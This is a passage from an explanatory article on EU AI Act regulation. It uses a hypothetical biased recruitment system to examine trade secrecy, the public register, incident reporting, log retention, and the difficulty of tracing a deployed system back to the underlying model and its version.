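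Kestrel's code and the weight it gives each part of a CV could be valuable to a competitor. The office's totals by age group have little commercial value except to prospective buyers, who ought to know them.

Marta's request for an explanation could meet the same objection. In a 2025 case about a credit score, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar right under data protection law. It held that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to an explanation. A court might well treat Article 86 the same way.

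When the AI Office supervises an AI system and finds a violation, it must publish the decision, the company's name and any penalty, while protecting confidential information. The public may therefore learn more from one published decision than from all the incident reports that preceded it.

### From an incident to a model

Suppose Kestrel reports the gap between older and younger jobseekers, and the regulator suspects that Orrin caused it. The regulator would need to connect the report to Kestrel's register entry, and then to the model and the version that scored Marta. The Act supports some of these connections better than others:

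| Connection | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| The office's entry to Kestrel's entry | A compulsory web address |
| Incident report to Kestrel's entry | Nothing in Article 73, though a reporting form could ask for it |
| Kestrel's entry to a version of Kestrel | An "unambiguous reference", but no field for the version |
| Kestrel's entry to Orrin | No field |
| Kestrel's technical file to Orrin | An account of third-party tools, for regulators only |
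| Orrin to every system built on it | No list |

The first connection clearly improves on the American inventory, where researchers had to match entries by title. Because the public register should be machine-readable, a journalist could use a short program to find every public body that has registered its use of Kestrel.

The regulator can probably trace Kestrel to Orrin too, but only by reading the technical file. If it can't get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. If one company had made both the model and the ranking software, the AI Office would normally have supervised both and received the incident report itself.

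Finding the exact version is harder. If Kestrel's software requests Orrin by an alias, the file may name the right model without showing which snapshot the alias pointed to in March, and an unannounced update could have changed the rankings. The system's logs might help, but the Act doesn't specifically require a recruitment system's logs to identify the snapshot. Kestrel and the office normally have to keep logs for only six months, so the logs may be gone if Marta complains after eight.

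The worst gap is that the regulator can't search the register for the systems that use a particular model. Suppose 60 registered systems use Orrin, and the regulator, knowing of only one, proves that Orrin marks down older applicants. To find the other 59, it would have to open the technical file of every recruitment system on the market or ask Orrin's developer for a list of customers. The developer may know who pays for access but not which of them rank jobseekers.

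Lawmakers could fix much of this by adding two fields to the provider's entry, one for the underlying model and one for its version. Providers already have to keep their entries up to date. Some would object that their choice of supplier is a trade secret, or that they change model versions too often to record each one. The EU could make the version field visible only to regulators and fill it in automatically from the provider's software. The supplier's name is harder to defend as a secret, since American agencies already publish many of their suppliers' names.
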